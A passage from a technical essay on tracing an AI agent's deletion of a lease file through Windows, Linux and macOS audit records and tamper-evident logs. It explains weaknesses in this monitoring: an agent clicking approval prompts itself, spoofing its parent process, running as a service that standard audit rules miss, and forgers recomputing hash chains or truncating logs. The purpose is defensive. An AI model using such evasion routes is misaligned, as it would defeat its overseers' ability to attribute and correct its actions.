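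On a normal work laptop, the employer would be in the first row. Even if it reached the third row, it might learn less than it hoped. If the agent always waits for approval, the approval click will count as a cause every time. If a planted sentence also led the agent to propose deleting the lease, replays without that sentence would also save the lease, so HANSARD would report both the sentence and the click as causes.

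HANSARD separates cause from accountability for this reason. To trace accountability from the agent to a person, it considers who could have foreseen the harm and who could have prevented it, and it leaves the verdict to others. Ana could have prevented the deletion by clicking Cancel. Whether she could have foreseen it depends on what was in the box. She could learn much more from a list with "lease.pdf (signed)" at the top than from "Delete 14 files". AUDIT's sample record of an approval contains the old permissions, the new ones and the user's ID, but not the question the user saw, so the employer would need an interaction record with the full text.

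It would also help to know how many such boxes Ana had seen that day. South warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many requests approve them without reading. In one of the paper's examples, a single instruction to an advertising agent leads to hundreds of separate operations within seconds, far more than anyone could review. If Ana had approved 60 requests that morning, each within a second, her click on the 61st is poor evidence that she agreed to lose the lease, although it is good evidence that she was at the laptop. It would be easy to record the number of earlier approvals and the time between the question and the click.

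Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, handles a similar problem in shopping with two signed records. The first contains the customer's general instruction, and the second contains approval of a particular purchase. A desktop agent could do the same, with one record for "tidy the folder" and another for "delete lease.pdf". But the protocol also lets the agent produce the second record itself when the purchase meets conditions the customer set in advance, so an investigator would have to check whether the customer or the agent produced it.

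The same doubt applies to the click on Ana's laptop. An agent that controls the mouse in her session might be able to click Allow itself, unless its software prevents this, and Windows would not record which of them clicked. Companies can avoid this problem by sending the request to another device. Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an existing standard, lets an agent ask for approval through the user's phone, with a message that describes the action. The login service would then have its own record of Ana's answer, separate from anything on the laptop, which might provide some of the independent confirmation that E3 requires. But if she had to pick up her phone for every file, she would probably soon approve those requests without reading them, too.

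## What macOS and Linux can record about an agent

A Windows file event records only one account, so it can name Ana or her agent, but not both. Since 2005, Linux's audit system has recorded both the account someone logged in with and the account a program is currently using. This lets a company find out which administrator was behind a command that ran as root, the account with full control of the system. The login field wasn't designed for AI agents, but it can also show which person was behind an agent's action. macOS has a similar field and better evidence about which program acted, but it doesn't save file events by default.

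### The login UID

Every Linux account has a number called a user ID, and the audit record of a deleted file includes two of these IDs. The uid field identifies the account the process is using at that moment, and the auid field records the login UID. According to Red Hat's *Appendix B. Audit System Reference*, Linux assigns the login UID when someone logs in, and every process then inherits it, even after a switch to another account.

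The record also contains a session number, ses, which is different for each login. Steve Grubb, a Red Hat engineer, explained that when a person uses sudo to run a program as another account, uid changes to that account, but auid and ses stay the same (Grubb (2017), in *auid of a script started by a daemon process*). He calls the session number "untamperable", which is slightly too strong. A process with enough privileges can set a new login UID, and with it a new session number, unless an administrator has locked the field. An agent in Ana's session can't do this with her ordinary privileges.

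Login programs set auid through a Linux-PAM module, *pam_loginuid*. According to its manual, only programs that begin a session should use it, such as the desktop login screen, the remote-login server sshd, and the schedulers crond and atd. The manual warns against adding it to sudo, because sudo would then overwrite the person's user ID in auid with that of the account they switched to. An employer that wants to rely on auid should first check that sudo doesn't use the module.

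The schedulers matter because agents can create jobs that run later. If Ana's agent schedules a deletion for midnight under her account, the audit record should still have her login UID, but with a new session number. The employer could trace the deletion to Ana, but not directly to the session in which the agent scheduled it.

### One deletion, four records

Suppose the lease is in a folder that Ana's employer audits on a Linux laptop, and the standard delete command, rm, removes it. The values in this table are illustrative. Ana's account is number 1000, and the agent's separate account, agent01, is number 1001.

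| Field | Ana types the command | Agent in Ana's shell | Agent under its own account, through sudo | Agent as a system service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| auid (who logged in) | 1000 (ana) | 1000 (ana) | 1000 (ana) | 4294967295 (unset) |
| uid (account in use) | 1000 (ana) | 1000 (ana) | 1001 (agent01) | 1001 (agent01) |
| ses (session) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4294967295 (unset) |
| exe (program) | /usr/bin/rm | /usr/bin/rm | /usr/bin/rm | /usr/bin/rm |
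| ppid (parent process) | 4100, Ana's shell | 4312, the agent's shell | 4390, the agent's shell | 1870, the agent's shell |

An agent running in Ana's own shell causes the same problem as on Windows. Only the parent process differs, and the deletion record contains just that process's number. To learn that process 4312 belonged to an agent, the investigator needs a record of that process starting, and Linux writes one only if an administrator has set a rule for it.

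With sudo, one record contains both identities, so the employer can see that agent01 deleted the lease in a session Ana had opened. If several people on a shared computer start agents under the agent01 account, the login UID still distinguishes one person's agent from another's. On Windows, the employer would need its own list to tell them apart.

This is still not a full delegation record. The login UID shows whose session the agent ran in, but not whether Ana asked for the deletion. She could also use sudo to act as agent01 herself, and then every field except the parent process would match the agent's. The employer can make this harder by letting her start only the agent's program under that account. agent01 also needs write access to the contracts folder, and it lacks Ana's settings and access keys, as a separate account does on Windows.

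A company that doesn't want a second account could start the agent through a fresh login as Ana, for instance by connecting to the same computer through sshd. Both user IDs would be hers, but the agent's actions should have their own session number. Someone would have to record which session was the agent's, because the number doesn't show it.

### Agents that run as services

An agent that works overnight or answers messages may run as a service. On most Linux systems, systemd starts services outside anyone's login, so their login UID (auid) is unset, which appears in the log as 4294967295. Todd, an administrator, posted an example from a web server to the Linux audit mailing list. Its auid and session ID (ses) were both unset, and its uid was 48, the web server's account.

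For a service, then, the log may identify the agent's account but not a person, or it may contain nothing. Todd noticed that the web server's activity was missing under a standard filter. *Why exclude unset auid in STIG rules*, an exchange on the same list, explains why. STIGs are security configuration guides for US military computers, and their Linux audit rules select people by looking for a login UID of 1000 or more. The unset value is also above 1000, so the rules exclude it to leave out services. This makes sense for a web server, but an agent running as a service could delete the lease without leaving a record under these rules.

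Another administrator asked whether a service could have a login UID of its own. Grubb (2021) replied that this would violate the design, because the audit tools treat the setting of a login UID as evidence that somebody has logged in. He suggested a rule that selects a program by its path instead. That suits a web server better than an agent, because an agent often starts other programs to do its work, and the program that deletes the lease is rm. A rule for the agent's account should catch both:

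```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S unlink,unlinkat -F uid=agent01
```

Services that work for several people are even harder. The administrator who wrote to Grubb in 2017 had logged in, used sudo, and started an application that other staff then used to reach files. The application's background processes inherited the administrator's login UID, so Linux recorded that UID for everything the other staff did through the application. Grubb suggested having systemd start the application, which would leave the login UID unset.

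The same choice applies to an agent that serves a whole team. If a colleague starts it from a shell, that colleague's name will appear in the record of every file the agent deletes, whereas no person's name will appear if systemd starts it. Running a separate copy for each person, under accounts such as agent-ana and agent-ben, would let the employer tell whom the agent was serving, but there would be more accounts to manage.

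Another weakness is that a process with an unset login UID needs no special permission to set it. A compromised agent service could in principle set it to Ana's number. The change should appear in the log as a login, so an investigator who finds Ana's login UID on a service's action should check how that session began.

### Why containers complicate the record

Many developers run agents in containers, which are groups of processes with their own view of the files and network. When Ana starts a container with Docker, a common container program, a background service creates it. The agent inside descends from that service, not from her shell, so its login UID is unset even though she typed the command. Podman, an alternative to Docker, starts containers directly from the user's shell, so the agent normally keeps Ana's login UID.

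Containers can also make the other fields harder to interpret. The agent may appear to be root inside its container while the host gives it an unprivileged user ID, and the file may have a path, such as /work/lease.pdf, that doesn't exist on the host.

Kernel developers proposed an audit container identifier to fix part of this. *audit: add container id*, one version of the proposal, would let container software assign a number to a container's first process. Every child process would inherit the number, and no process could remove it. The log would attach the number to each event and record when the last process in the container ended. A company could then run each agent in its own container and search the log for that container's number. Someone would still have to keep a list linking numbers to agents and people.

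The proposal progressed slowly. Paul Moore, who maintains the kernel's audit code, was still reviewing its eleventh version in October 2021 (Moore, 2021, *Audit container ID patchset v11 comments*). A company should therefore check that its kernel has the field before planning to use it.

### Tagging the agent's process tree

Security tools on Linux can also label an agent using eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel. A tool can attach one of these programs to events such as a process starting or a file opening. If the tool recognises the agent's first process, it can mark that process and copy the mark to every child process. Each event then shows whether it came from the agent, so the investigator doesn't have to rebuild the process lineage.

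In *Your AI Agent Is Indistinguishable From Malware*, Slipper, whose company sells secure virtual machines for agents, presents iron-sensor, an open-source tool that does this. It adds a field called in_agent_subtree to each event. Slipper tested it on a computer running the agent OpenClaw and asked the agent to install and use 250 randomly chosen add-ons. The agent installed 223, and the tool produced more than 16,000 events. In one sequence, the agent wrote a script, made it executable and ran it, all within three milliseconds. All three events had the in_agent_subtree tag, even though the programs were the ordinary shell and the standard tool for changing permissions.

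An employer can learn more from the tag than from the program name, and the tag works when Ana and her agent share an account. But in Slipper's sample it is only true or false, so it wouldn't distinguish two agents on the same computer. It also depends on the tool recognising the agent. Slipper reports that OpenClaw had systemd start some new processes. Those processes are children of systemd, so a mark that passes only from parent to child wouldn't reach them.

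The tag also misses actions an agent takes through a program it didn't start. If an agent deletes the lease by clicking in the file manager on Ana's desktop, the record has her uid and auid and no agent tag, even if the agent has its own account.

Linux can provide very good evidence of the changes an agent makes directly to files. Chen and colleagues used monitoring tools, including the audit system and eBPF, to reconstruct which process made each change to the agent's saved files. They conclude that the main limitation was not what the operating system could observe. But an ordinary Linux laptop writes file events to the audit log only where an administrator has set rules for them, and some distributions don't install the audit service by default.

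### The macOS log that Apple turned off

macOS has an older audit system called OpenBSM, which writes a log of events such as opening files and starting processes. Apple deprecated it in macOS 11 and disabled it in macOS 14, and plans to remove it, according to a notice reproduced in *BSM audit can't work in macOS 14 Sonoma beta*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. An administrator could still turn it back on in macOS 14 by copying an example configuration file, enabling the service and restarting the computer.

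Some organisations still depend on OpenBSM, the old macOS audit service. The US Defense Information Systems Agency's *macOS 26 (Tahoe) Security Technical Implementation Guide* (February 2026) tells administrators to check that it is enabled. Tenable's *3.1 Ensure Security Auditing Is Enabled*, a published check for macOS 14, gives a reason to use it, describing it as the only such logging included in macOS because the products that use Apple's replacement come from other companies. Ana's employer could use OpenBSM now if her version of macOS still has it, but relying on it long term would be risky.

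### What Endpoint Security reports about a process

The replacement is Endpoint Security, a programming interface that Apple introduced in macOS Catalina. Apple describes it as a source of events for third-party antivirus, EDR and data-protection products. A product registers as a client, subscribes to specific kinds of event, and receives them as they happen. Apple's *Event Types* lists file deletions, renames and writes, among many others.

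Endpoint Security delivers events but does not keep a searchable history of them. If no product was collecting events when the lease disappeared, Ana's employer can't retrieve them. The command-line tool eslogger, which Apple added in macOS Ventura, can print the events without another company's product, but somebody has to start it before the deletion.

Each event a product collects includes a detailed description of the process behind it. Apple's *es_process_t* lists the fields, and five kinds are useful for finding agents.

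| Evidence | What it contains | Weakness when looking for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The user ID, in a data structure called an audit token | Ana's, if the agent runs in her session |
| Parent | The current parent process and the original one | The parent may have ended long before |
| Responsible process | The process that macOS holds responsible for this one | May be Terminal for a coding agent |
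| Code signature | The program's signing identifier and its developer's team identifier | Belongs to rm, not the agent, when the agent runs rm |
| Coalition | A group of related processes, such as those of one app | An agent in Terminal may share a group with Ana's own commands |

The audit token can also contain an audit user ID, the macOS counterpart of the Linux login UID. If Ana uses sudo to start an agent under a second account, a security product should be able to record both her user ID and the second account's. A product that records only the current user ID would miss Ana's.

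The signature is the clearest advantage over the name-based checks that researchers have fooled on Windows. macOS validates a program's signature before running it, so another program renamed "codex" would not acquire OpenAI's signature. According to Apple, macOS checks each part of the program only as it loads that part, so a valid signature at the start doesn't mean macOS has checked the whole file.

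The parent fields need more careful reading because a process's listed parent can change. In a post on Apple's Endpoint Security forum, a developer described a worker process on macOS 15.6.1 that started a child process, which started a third process and then exited. The third process kept writing to a file, but its parent was now listed as process 1, launchd, which starts most other processes on a Mac. An investigator could use the original parent field to trace the third process back to the worker if the product had saved the earlier events.

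Coalitions might solve this more simply. Another developer on the same forum reported in October 2026 that seven processes had stayed in an app's coalition after the app ended. Processes started by an agent's desktop app could therefore keep a shared group label after the app exits, much like the eBPF tag on Linux. The developer was studying how to stop leftover processes and ran the tests in a virtual machine with one of Apple's main system protections off, so attribution would still need testing on an ordinary Mac.

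### Who may receive the events

According to *Building a Firewall ...via Endpoint Security!?* (Wardle, 2026), the standard kind of Endpoint Security client has to run as root and needs an entitlement, which is a permission that Apple grants to the developer. The user or the company's device-management system also has to give it Full Disk Access. These restrictions protect privacy, because a program that receives all Endpoint Security events can follow everything Ana does on her Mac.

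They also give Apple much of the control over who can offer attribution tools. One developer applied for the entitlement on 30 September 2026 for a product meant to protect Macs from unauthorised actions by AI agents. By 1 December, Apple had granted the development version, but the one needed for distribution was still pending. Another developer complained that changes in macOS 27.3 made Full Disk Access harder to enable for customers without device management. Small companies and home users are the most likely to lack device management.

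macOS 27 also lets a program create a client that covers only its descendant processes, according to Apple's *es_new_descendants_client*. A developer's post, *Is there some tutorial for the new es_new_descendants_client function?*, describes this client as needing neither root privileges nor the user's privacy approval. If that is right, an agent's maker could record the file activity of every command the agent starts without watching the rest of Ana's work. This would answer much of the privacy objection to telemetry, but the agent's maker would again be collecting the evidence.

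The developer also points out that a Mac app normally opens another app by asking launchd to start it, so the second app isn't a descendant of the first. If an agent opens Word this way to edit a lease, the narrower client would not cover Word. On Windows, Word's parent process can show which program started it.

### When the agent controls Finder

An agent can operate other Mac apps in two main ways. With the Accessibility permission, it can click and type in their windows. With the Automation permission, it can send them commands directly. If an agent uses either method to delete a file through Finder, the macOS file manager, Finder performs the deletion. This table shows the fields an investigator should expect from Endpoint Security, again with illustrative values.

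| Field | Ana types a command in Terminal | Desktop agent runs the same command | Agent has Finder delete the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ID | 501 (ana) | 501 (ana) | 501 (ana) |
| Program | /bin/rm | /bin/rm | Finder |
| Signature | Apple's | Apple's | Apple's |
| Parent | Ana's shell | A shell the agent started | launchd |
| Responsible process | Terminal | The agent's app | Finder |
| Event | Deletion | Deletion | Rename, as the file moves to the Trash |

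The last column would look the same if Ana dragged the lease to the Trash herself. The file is deleted only when somebody empties the Trash. If Ana does that a week later, her action will produce the only deletion event for the lease, and the investigator will have to find the earlier rename to learn when the file left the folder.

Wardle lists an event, which Apple added in macOS 15.4, for changes to privacy permissions. A product that saved this event could show when Ana allowed the agent to control other apps. If she never did, the employer could probably rule out this route. If she did, the event proves only that the agent was able to control them, and a record of its clicks or commands would have to come from the agent's own log.

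When a system service acts for an agent, the log may name the service instead of the agent. Wardle examined undocumented network events in macOS 26.4 and found some that listed the acting process as mDNSResponder, which looks up internet addresses for other programs. It runs under a system account, so neither the process nor the account would identify Ana or her agent. Wardle believes another field in these events identifies the program that made the request. But in a test with curl, a command-line download tool, that field contained the path of Apple's web-browsing component, even though curl had made the connection. Until Apple documents the field, investigators can't rely on it to identify an agent.

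iCloud Drive raises a similar problem for files. A developer using macOS 26.6.2 wanted to connect the process that requested a write, the one that received the request and the one that changed the file. The developer could match some entries in the Mac's diagnostic log to a particular file, but had found no way to identify which process received an individual request. An agent's edit to a lease in iCloud could therefore be harder to trace than the same edit in an ordinary folder.

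### The three systems compared

Neither Linux's identity fields nor the process fields Apple documented in 2026 show whether an account or process belongs to an AI agent. On both systems, an administrator can reserve an ordinary account for an agent, but its audit records will look like any other account's. Windows has an account type built for agents, but it was still in preview when last documented. An agent's own transcripts depend less on the operating system than audit logs do.

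| | Windows | Linux | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account for the agent | Purpose-built account, in preview | Ordinary account, which an administrator sets up | Ordinary account, which an administrator sets up |
| Person also recorded | No; a file event has one account | Yes, as auid, if the agent starts in the person's session; not if it runs as a service | Available as the audit user ID, if a security product saves it |
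| Mediated actions visible as the agent's | Only if the app runs under the agent's account | Only if the app runs under the agent's account | Only if the app runs under the agent's account; permission changes are visible since macOS 15.4 |
| File deletions recorded by default | No | No; an administrator has to set a rule | No; OpenBSM is off, and Endpoint Security needs a product or tool to collect its events |

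## Whether the log itself can be trusted

Windows, Linux and macOS produce their records on the computer the agent uses, and someone with enough control of that computer can change or delete them. An attacker might do this to hide a break-in, and an employee or administrator might do it to shift blame. In its October 2025 principles for agents on Windows, Microsoft wrote that agents must be able to produce logs of their activities and that "Windows should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log". A tamper-evident log is designed to reveal later changes or deletions, though not necessarily to prevent them.

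### Microsoft's aim and what followed

The principle seems to describe a log that the agent writes and a second record that Windows uses to check it. An investigator who compares an agent's transcript with the Security log already does this check by hand. Microsoft says that agents "must" be able to produce logs, but only that Windows "should" be able to verify them. It doesn't specify how Windows would verify the logs, which actions Windows would record, who would hold any keys or who could run the check.

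Microsoft's later publications say little more about whether the log can be trusted. The four principles in *Securing AI agents on Windows* cover separate accounts, limited privileges, trusted signatures and privacy, but not the audit log. *Preparing for what's next* (2025) repeats those four and announces that Windows will soon include the functions of Sysmon, a tool for detailed security logging. This would give investigators more events but wouldn't make the events harder to alter. In June 2026, Microsoft promised "full auditability" for agents in isolated sessions with their own local ID. The IDs attribute each entry correctly but don't stop anyone from changing it afterwards.

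The October 2026 announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, argues that "an agent cannot be its own security authority", so something outside the agent has to enforce its limits. The same reasoning would support a log that the agent can't write to, but Microsoft uses it to justify limits on file and network access. As of early December 2026, Microsoft does not appear to have shipped the tamper-evident log or published a specification for it.

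The nearest thing is a log of requests to connectors. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes a proxy, a program that passes requests between agents and the connectors registered with Windows, "logging every interaction for compliance". An agent can use the File Explorer connector to read and change files. If Ana's agent deleted the lease this way, the proxy would log the request, and Windows would have a record that the agent didn't write. The proxy would not log a PowerShell command or a mouse click. In its prerelease documentation, Microsoft tells users and administrators that they can audit these interactions, but it describes no protection for the log.

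### A chain of hashes

Most tamper-evident logs start with a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte code. Changing one letter of the data gives an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same code.

A hash chain connects each record to everything before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)
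```

Here r_i is the record, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The software hashes each new record together with the previous hash, starting from a fixed value h_0.

Suppose a log has three records and someone wants to blame Ana for deleting the lease. They change "powershell.exe" to "explorer.exe" in record 2, so that she seems to have deleted it by hand. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

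| Record | Original text | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:07, agent.exe starts powershell.exe | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03:08, powershell.exe deletes lease.pdf | b94a | 3f60 |
| 3 | 14:05:12, winword.exe opens rent.docx | 05d3 | e812 |

An investigator who recalculates the chain gets 3f60 for record 2, finds b94a in the log, and knows that something has changed. If the forger replaces b94a with 3f60, the mismatch moves to record 3, because the software calculated 05d3 from b94a. But the forger can also replace 05d3 with e812, which makes the whole chain consistent again.

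Anyone who controls the machine can do this, since the formula is public and needs no secret. A laptop could recalculate a million short records in seconds. A hash chain on its own therefore catches only a careless forger. But it does save the employer from having to protect every record separately. If the employer keeps the final hash, 05d3, somewhere the forger can't reach, the forged chain will fail the comparison.

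### Keeping a secret or a copy out of reach

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described one solution in 1998 in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The laptop and a trusted computer start with the same secret key. For each record, the laptop uses the current key to calculate an authentication code, which nobody can produce without that key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one.

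If an attacker takes over the laptop just before record 500, they can find key 500 and calculate every later key, but they can't run the hash function backwards to get key 499. The trusted computer still has the starting key, so it can calculate every key and check every code. If the attacker changes an earlier record, such as 213, the check fails.

This method protects only the history up to the takeover. An attacker who took over before deleting the lease could write a false record of the deletion with a valid code. The method also fails if an old key survives, for example in a backup of the laptop's memory.

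Another solution is to send a copy of each record to a different computer. An investigator can learn more from a copy than from a hash, because the copy shows what the altered record used to contain. But the other computer then holds a detailed account of Ana's work. An employer worried about this could send only the latest hash, which reveals almost nothing about her but still exposes a change.

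The laptop's own hardware can also hold the value. Windows 11 officially requires a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with registers that software can "extend" but not set directly. Extending a register replaces its value with a hash of the old value and a new input, which is the same calculation the hash chain uses. A forger who knows the chain should now end in e812 can't put e812 into a register that already contains 05d3. These registers reset when the computer restarts, so the logging software has to save signed readings or use one of the TPM's counters that only go up.

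The TPM can't check whether the record it receives from the logging software is accurate. An employer would also want to know that nobody had tampered with Windows itself. Windows baseline protection, the preview feature that Noureen describes, could help because it combines several protections, including Secure Boot, into one state that a company can verify with evidence from the hardware. That evidence would be a reason to trust the system that writes the log, but the feature doesn't protect the log's records.

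### Proving one record in a million

To check the lease record against the end of a simple hash chain, an investigator needs every record that came after it. In a log of a million records, those later records could include everything Ana did for weeks.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the process until one hash, called the root, is left. Each round halves the number of hashes, so a million records (about 2²⁰) take about 20 rounds.

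To prove that the lease record is in the log, the employer supplies the record and the one neighbouring hash needed at each level. The investigator hashes the record, joins the result to the first neighbouring hash, hashes the pair, and continues this way up the tree. If the final result matches a root the investigator already trusts, nobody has changed the record since the software calculated that root. The proof needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 640 bytes. A log of two million records would need only one more hash.

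In a dispute, this lets the employer show Ana or an outside expert the record of the deletion without revealing the rest of her activity. The software should add a random value to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess what a neighbouring record contained, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

A Merkle tree also allows a short proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's, in the same order, with new records only at the end. Public logs of website certificates already use such proofs. HANSARD, a design by Sardianos and colleagues for investigating groups of agents, would apply the idea by continuously publishing Merkle roots to a log that nobody can shorten or rewrite unnoticed.

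### Cutting off the end of the log

A forger may find it easier to remove records than to change them. If someone deletes records 2 and 3 from the example, record 1 and its hash, 7c1e, still form a valid chain. Nothing in the shorter log shows that it was ever longer. Restoring the log from last week's backup has the same effect.

To detect this, an investigator needs a recent checkpoint from outside the laptop. A checkpoint is a trusted statement of the log's length and latest hash or root at a given time. Suppose the last checkpoint, at 14:00, covers 5,200 records, and the deletion of the lease at 14:03 is record 5,213. At 14:04 an attacker cuts the log back to 5,200 records. The log still matches the checkpoint, but the record of the deletion is gone. If the laptop had sent another checkpoint at 14:03:30, the shortened log would not match it.

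An attacker can therefore erase as much history as accumulates between checkpoints. With evolving keys, the attacker can't add valid records after the cut, because the laptop has already erased the key for record 5,201. The log would have to stop at 14:00, which would look odd if Ana was working all afternoon, but less odd if she normally closes her laptop at about that time.

### What Windows and Linux do now

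When someone clears the Security log in the usual way, Windows writes event 1102, which includes the account that cleared it. Windows writes event 104 when someone clears certain other logs this way. Software from the security company Trend Micro can collect event 104. Ana's employer would learn from event 1102 that somebody had erased the evidence, but not what the evidence was.

These events don't reveal more careful tampering. Windows event files contain checksums that can detect accidental damage, but a forger can recalculate them as easily as the simple hash chain. In 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked a set of hacking tools that could hide individual records in a Windows log without clearing it. Researchers widely attribute the tools to the US National Security Agency. The Dutch security company Fox-IT found that the hidden records remained in the file, and published a way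 to recover them.

Evidence can also disappear without tampering. By default, the Windows Security log holds about 20 megabytes and then overwrites its oldest events. An agent that uses many files in an audited folder could fill the log quickly, so the employer should raise the limit or copy the events elsewhere.

Windows can send copies of logged events to another computer through Windows Event Forwarding, which an administrator has to set up. In its normal mode, it may wait up to 15 minutes before sending a batch, but a faster mode reduces the wait to 30 seconds. With the faster mode, the record of a deletion at 14:03:08 should reach the other computer by about 14:03:38, and an attacker on Ana's laptop could no longer alter that copy. The attacker could still stop later events from leaving the laptop, and the employer would then have to work out whether an attack or a lost network connection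 was the cause. EDR software that sends its telemetry to a central service gives similar protection.

Makers of agent tools have begun to offer the same arrangement. Docker's *Audit logs* describes records for sandboxes, the restricted environments in which developers can run agents on their own machines. Each record shows who made a request, what it was, and whether company policy allowed or blocked it. A company can forward the records to its central security system. Because the records cover policy decisions, a request recorded as allowed may not have been completed.

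For cloud computers under Windows 365 for Agents, Microsoft spreads the evidence across four services. Agent 365 holds the user's prompt and the agent's task, Entra holds sign-ins by both the user and the agent, Defender holds security alerts, and Purview holds records of data access. Someone who took over the cloud computer would not automatically control those services. This is the most complete arrangement Microsoft offers, but it depends on one company's services and on the customer's administrators. It also doesn't cover an agent on Ana's laptop.

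The systemd journal, the standard log on most Linux systems, is much closer to Schneier and Kelsey's design. It can "seal" its files with a key that changes every 15 minutes by default. The administrator runs a command that creates the first key and a separate verification key, which should be stored on another device. The command can display the verification key as a QR code for a phone to scan. An attacker who takes over the laptop can alter what the journal has recorded since the last seal, but a check with the verification key should detect changes to earlier entries.

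In practice, sealing may offer weaker protection. In 2023, researchers reported flaws in systemd version 253. According to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, an attacker could change past events in a sealed file, or cut the file short and resume sealing, without causing an error in the integrity check. Systemd's developers reportedly denied that any of this was a security vulnerability, according to the same catalogue. Before relying on sealing, a company should test whether its version of systemd detects these changes.

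Sealing covers only the journal, not the separate audit log where Linux usually keeps the login UID. To protect the record of whose login an agent ran under, an employer has to send audit events to the journal too, or forward them to another machine.

| Protection | What an attacker in control of the laptop can still do | How an investigator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Security log alone | Clear it, or edit individual records | Event 1102, if the attacker clears it in the usual way |
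| Windows Event Forwarding | Erase events not yet sent, and stop or falsify later ones | The forwarded copy differs from the laptop's, or events stop arriving |
| Linux journal sealing | Alter entries since the last seal, and possibly older ones in versions with the 2023 flaws | A check with the verification key |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree with outside checkpoints | Alter or remove records since the last checkpoint, and falsify later ones | The log doesn't match a checkpoint |

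### False and missing entries

All these methods protect a record only after the software has written it, so they preserve a false record just as well as a true one. If an agent writes in its transcript that a backup succeeded when it didn't, sealing the transcript would not correct the error and might make people trust the transcript more.

Records from the operating system can be false too. Elastic, writing about Windows event tracing, warns that a trusted source may be "just blindly logging client-supplied data". For example, Windows allows a program to choose another running process as the parent of one it starts, and some legitimate software needs this. A malicious agent could start PowerShell and choose File Explorer as the parent. In a log that records only the chosen parent, PowerShell would appear to have been started from Ana's desktop instead of by the agent, even though every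 hash would be correct.

Missing entries are harder to find. Sardianos and colleagues write that tamper-evident logging "proves integrity, never completeness". If nobody turned on file auditing, even an intact hash chain will contain no record of the lease's deletion, and an investigator who assumes the chain is complete will wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

HANSARD would reduce this problem by numbering the entries for each route an agent can use, such as tool calls or messages to other agents. If the log goes from entry 41 to entry 43, an investigator knows that one is missing. The numbers only help with routes that the system monitors, so before the agent starts work, the company would publish a signed list of the routes it records and the known routes it doesn't. Ana's employer could then distinguish a deletion that its system should have recorded from one that it had no way to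 record.

The party that runs the recorder might also be dishonest. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can prevent this kind of deception if one party controls all the evidence. Their highest grade of evidence, E3, therefore requires recorders under separate control, so that a false entry in one should conflict with another. An ordinary office could realistically approximate this by comparing the laptop's log with that of the online document store. This works for a lease that the agent also deleted online, but there may be no outside record of a file that existed only on the laptop.

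### Administrators as investigators

Microsoft, on the same page where it promises a tamper-evident log, also says that "admin, local system, etc." should have no special access to an agent, and that only the owner it acts for should. This makes sense for privacy, since Ana may tell her agent things she wouldn't tell her employer's IT department. It also makes the log more reliable. If an administrator could secretly give Ana's agent instructions, the log would show her agent deleting the lease, and nobody could tell whose idea it was.

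But investigators usually work as administrators, or ask administrators to collect evidence for them. Whether the principle hinders them depends on what "access to an agent" means. If it means controlling the agent or using its credentials, an administrator can still read the Windows log. Microsoft seems to mean this, since it expects administrators to observe agents with their usual event-log tools. If access also covers the agent's conversations and memory, the administrator could learn that the agent deleted the lease but would need Ana's help to learn why, which would be a serious problem if Ana were the suspect.

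Windows also has no obvious way to enforce the principle. Microsoft says the agent workspace relies on security boundaries that it defends under its long-standing criteria for fixing flaws. Under those criteria, administrators are part of the trusted core of Windows, so no firm boundary separates them from the rest of the system. An administrator can take ownership of an agent's files, install software to monitor the agent, or clear the Security log. Microsoft would need something stronger than a separate Windows account, such as encryption with keys that the laptop's administrator doesn't have.

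Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 design encrypts each record with its own key, so the trusted computer can give an investigator the keys to some records and not others. With a similar design, Ana's employer could let the security team read file events at any time but require a second person's approval, perhaps from the legal department, before anyone opened her conversation with the agent. It could also let investigators read the Windows logs without making them administrators, by adding them to Windows' built-in Event Log Readers group.

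Separating these roles would not stop an administrator from turning off auditing before the agent starts work. Windows normally records a change to the audit policy as event 4719, which includes the account that made the change. If the laptop had already forwarded that event to a computer run by somebody else, the employer could find out who turned off auditing and when. The employer would still have no record of what the agent did while auditing was off.

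## What the record proves when someone must answer for the damage

Suppose the deleted lease belonged to a client of Ana's employer, nobody has another signed copy, and the client loses money as a result. The audit trail can help establish who deleted the lease, but responsibility for the loss depends on contracts, duties of care and who could have prevented it. Courts and employers also have their own standards for the evidence they will accept.

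Proving that an agent did the damage may not change who is responsible for it. Even if a sealed log proves that agent01 deleted lease.pdf at 14:03:08, the client's contract is still with Ana's employer, and the employer can't pass the claim on to software.

The amount of proof required also varies. In an English criminal trial, the jurors must be sure. In a civil claim, the claimant usually only has to show that something is more likely than not. An employer deciding whether to discipline Ana may need even less. British employment tribunals, for instance, consider whether the employer had reasonable grounds for its belief after a reasonable investigation, even if the belief later proves wrong. An edit that scores 75 in Security Risk Advisors' points system might justify a conversation with Ana, but it wouldn't be enough to make a jury sure.

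### The Trojan horse defence

Defendants blamed software long before AI agents existed. In the Trojan horse defence, a defendant accepts that the harmful act came from their computer but says that malware planted by someone else carried it out.

The best-known example is R v Caffrey, which a jury at Southwark Crown Court in London decided in October 2003. Two years earlier, an attack had severely slowed the web systems of the Port of Houston. The prosecution said that Aaron Caffrey, a teenager from Dorset, had been aiming at another chat-room user and hit the port by mistake. According to The Register (2003), both sides agreed that the attack came from Caffrey's home PC. Examiners found attack tools on it but no trace of a Trojan. According to a news report archived by Packet Storm, one attack script contained the words "coded by Aaron".

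Caffrey said attackers had taken control of his PC. When the prosecution pointed out that there was no Trojan on it, he argued that the Trojan had deleted itself. The prosecution replied that no such technology existed, according to SCL's *Driving a Trojan Horse and Cart through the Computer Misuse Act*. The defence also suggested that a hacker had altered the computer's logs, though an expert witness saw no sign of planted evidence, according to a ZDNet UK report that Feher copied to a security mailing list. The jury acquitted Caffrey after three hours.

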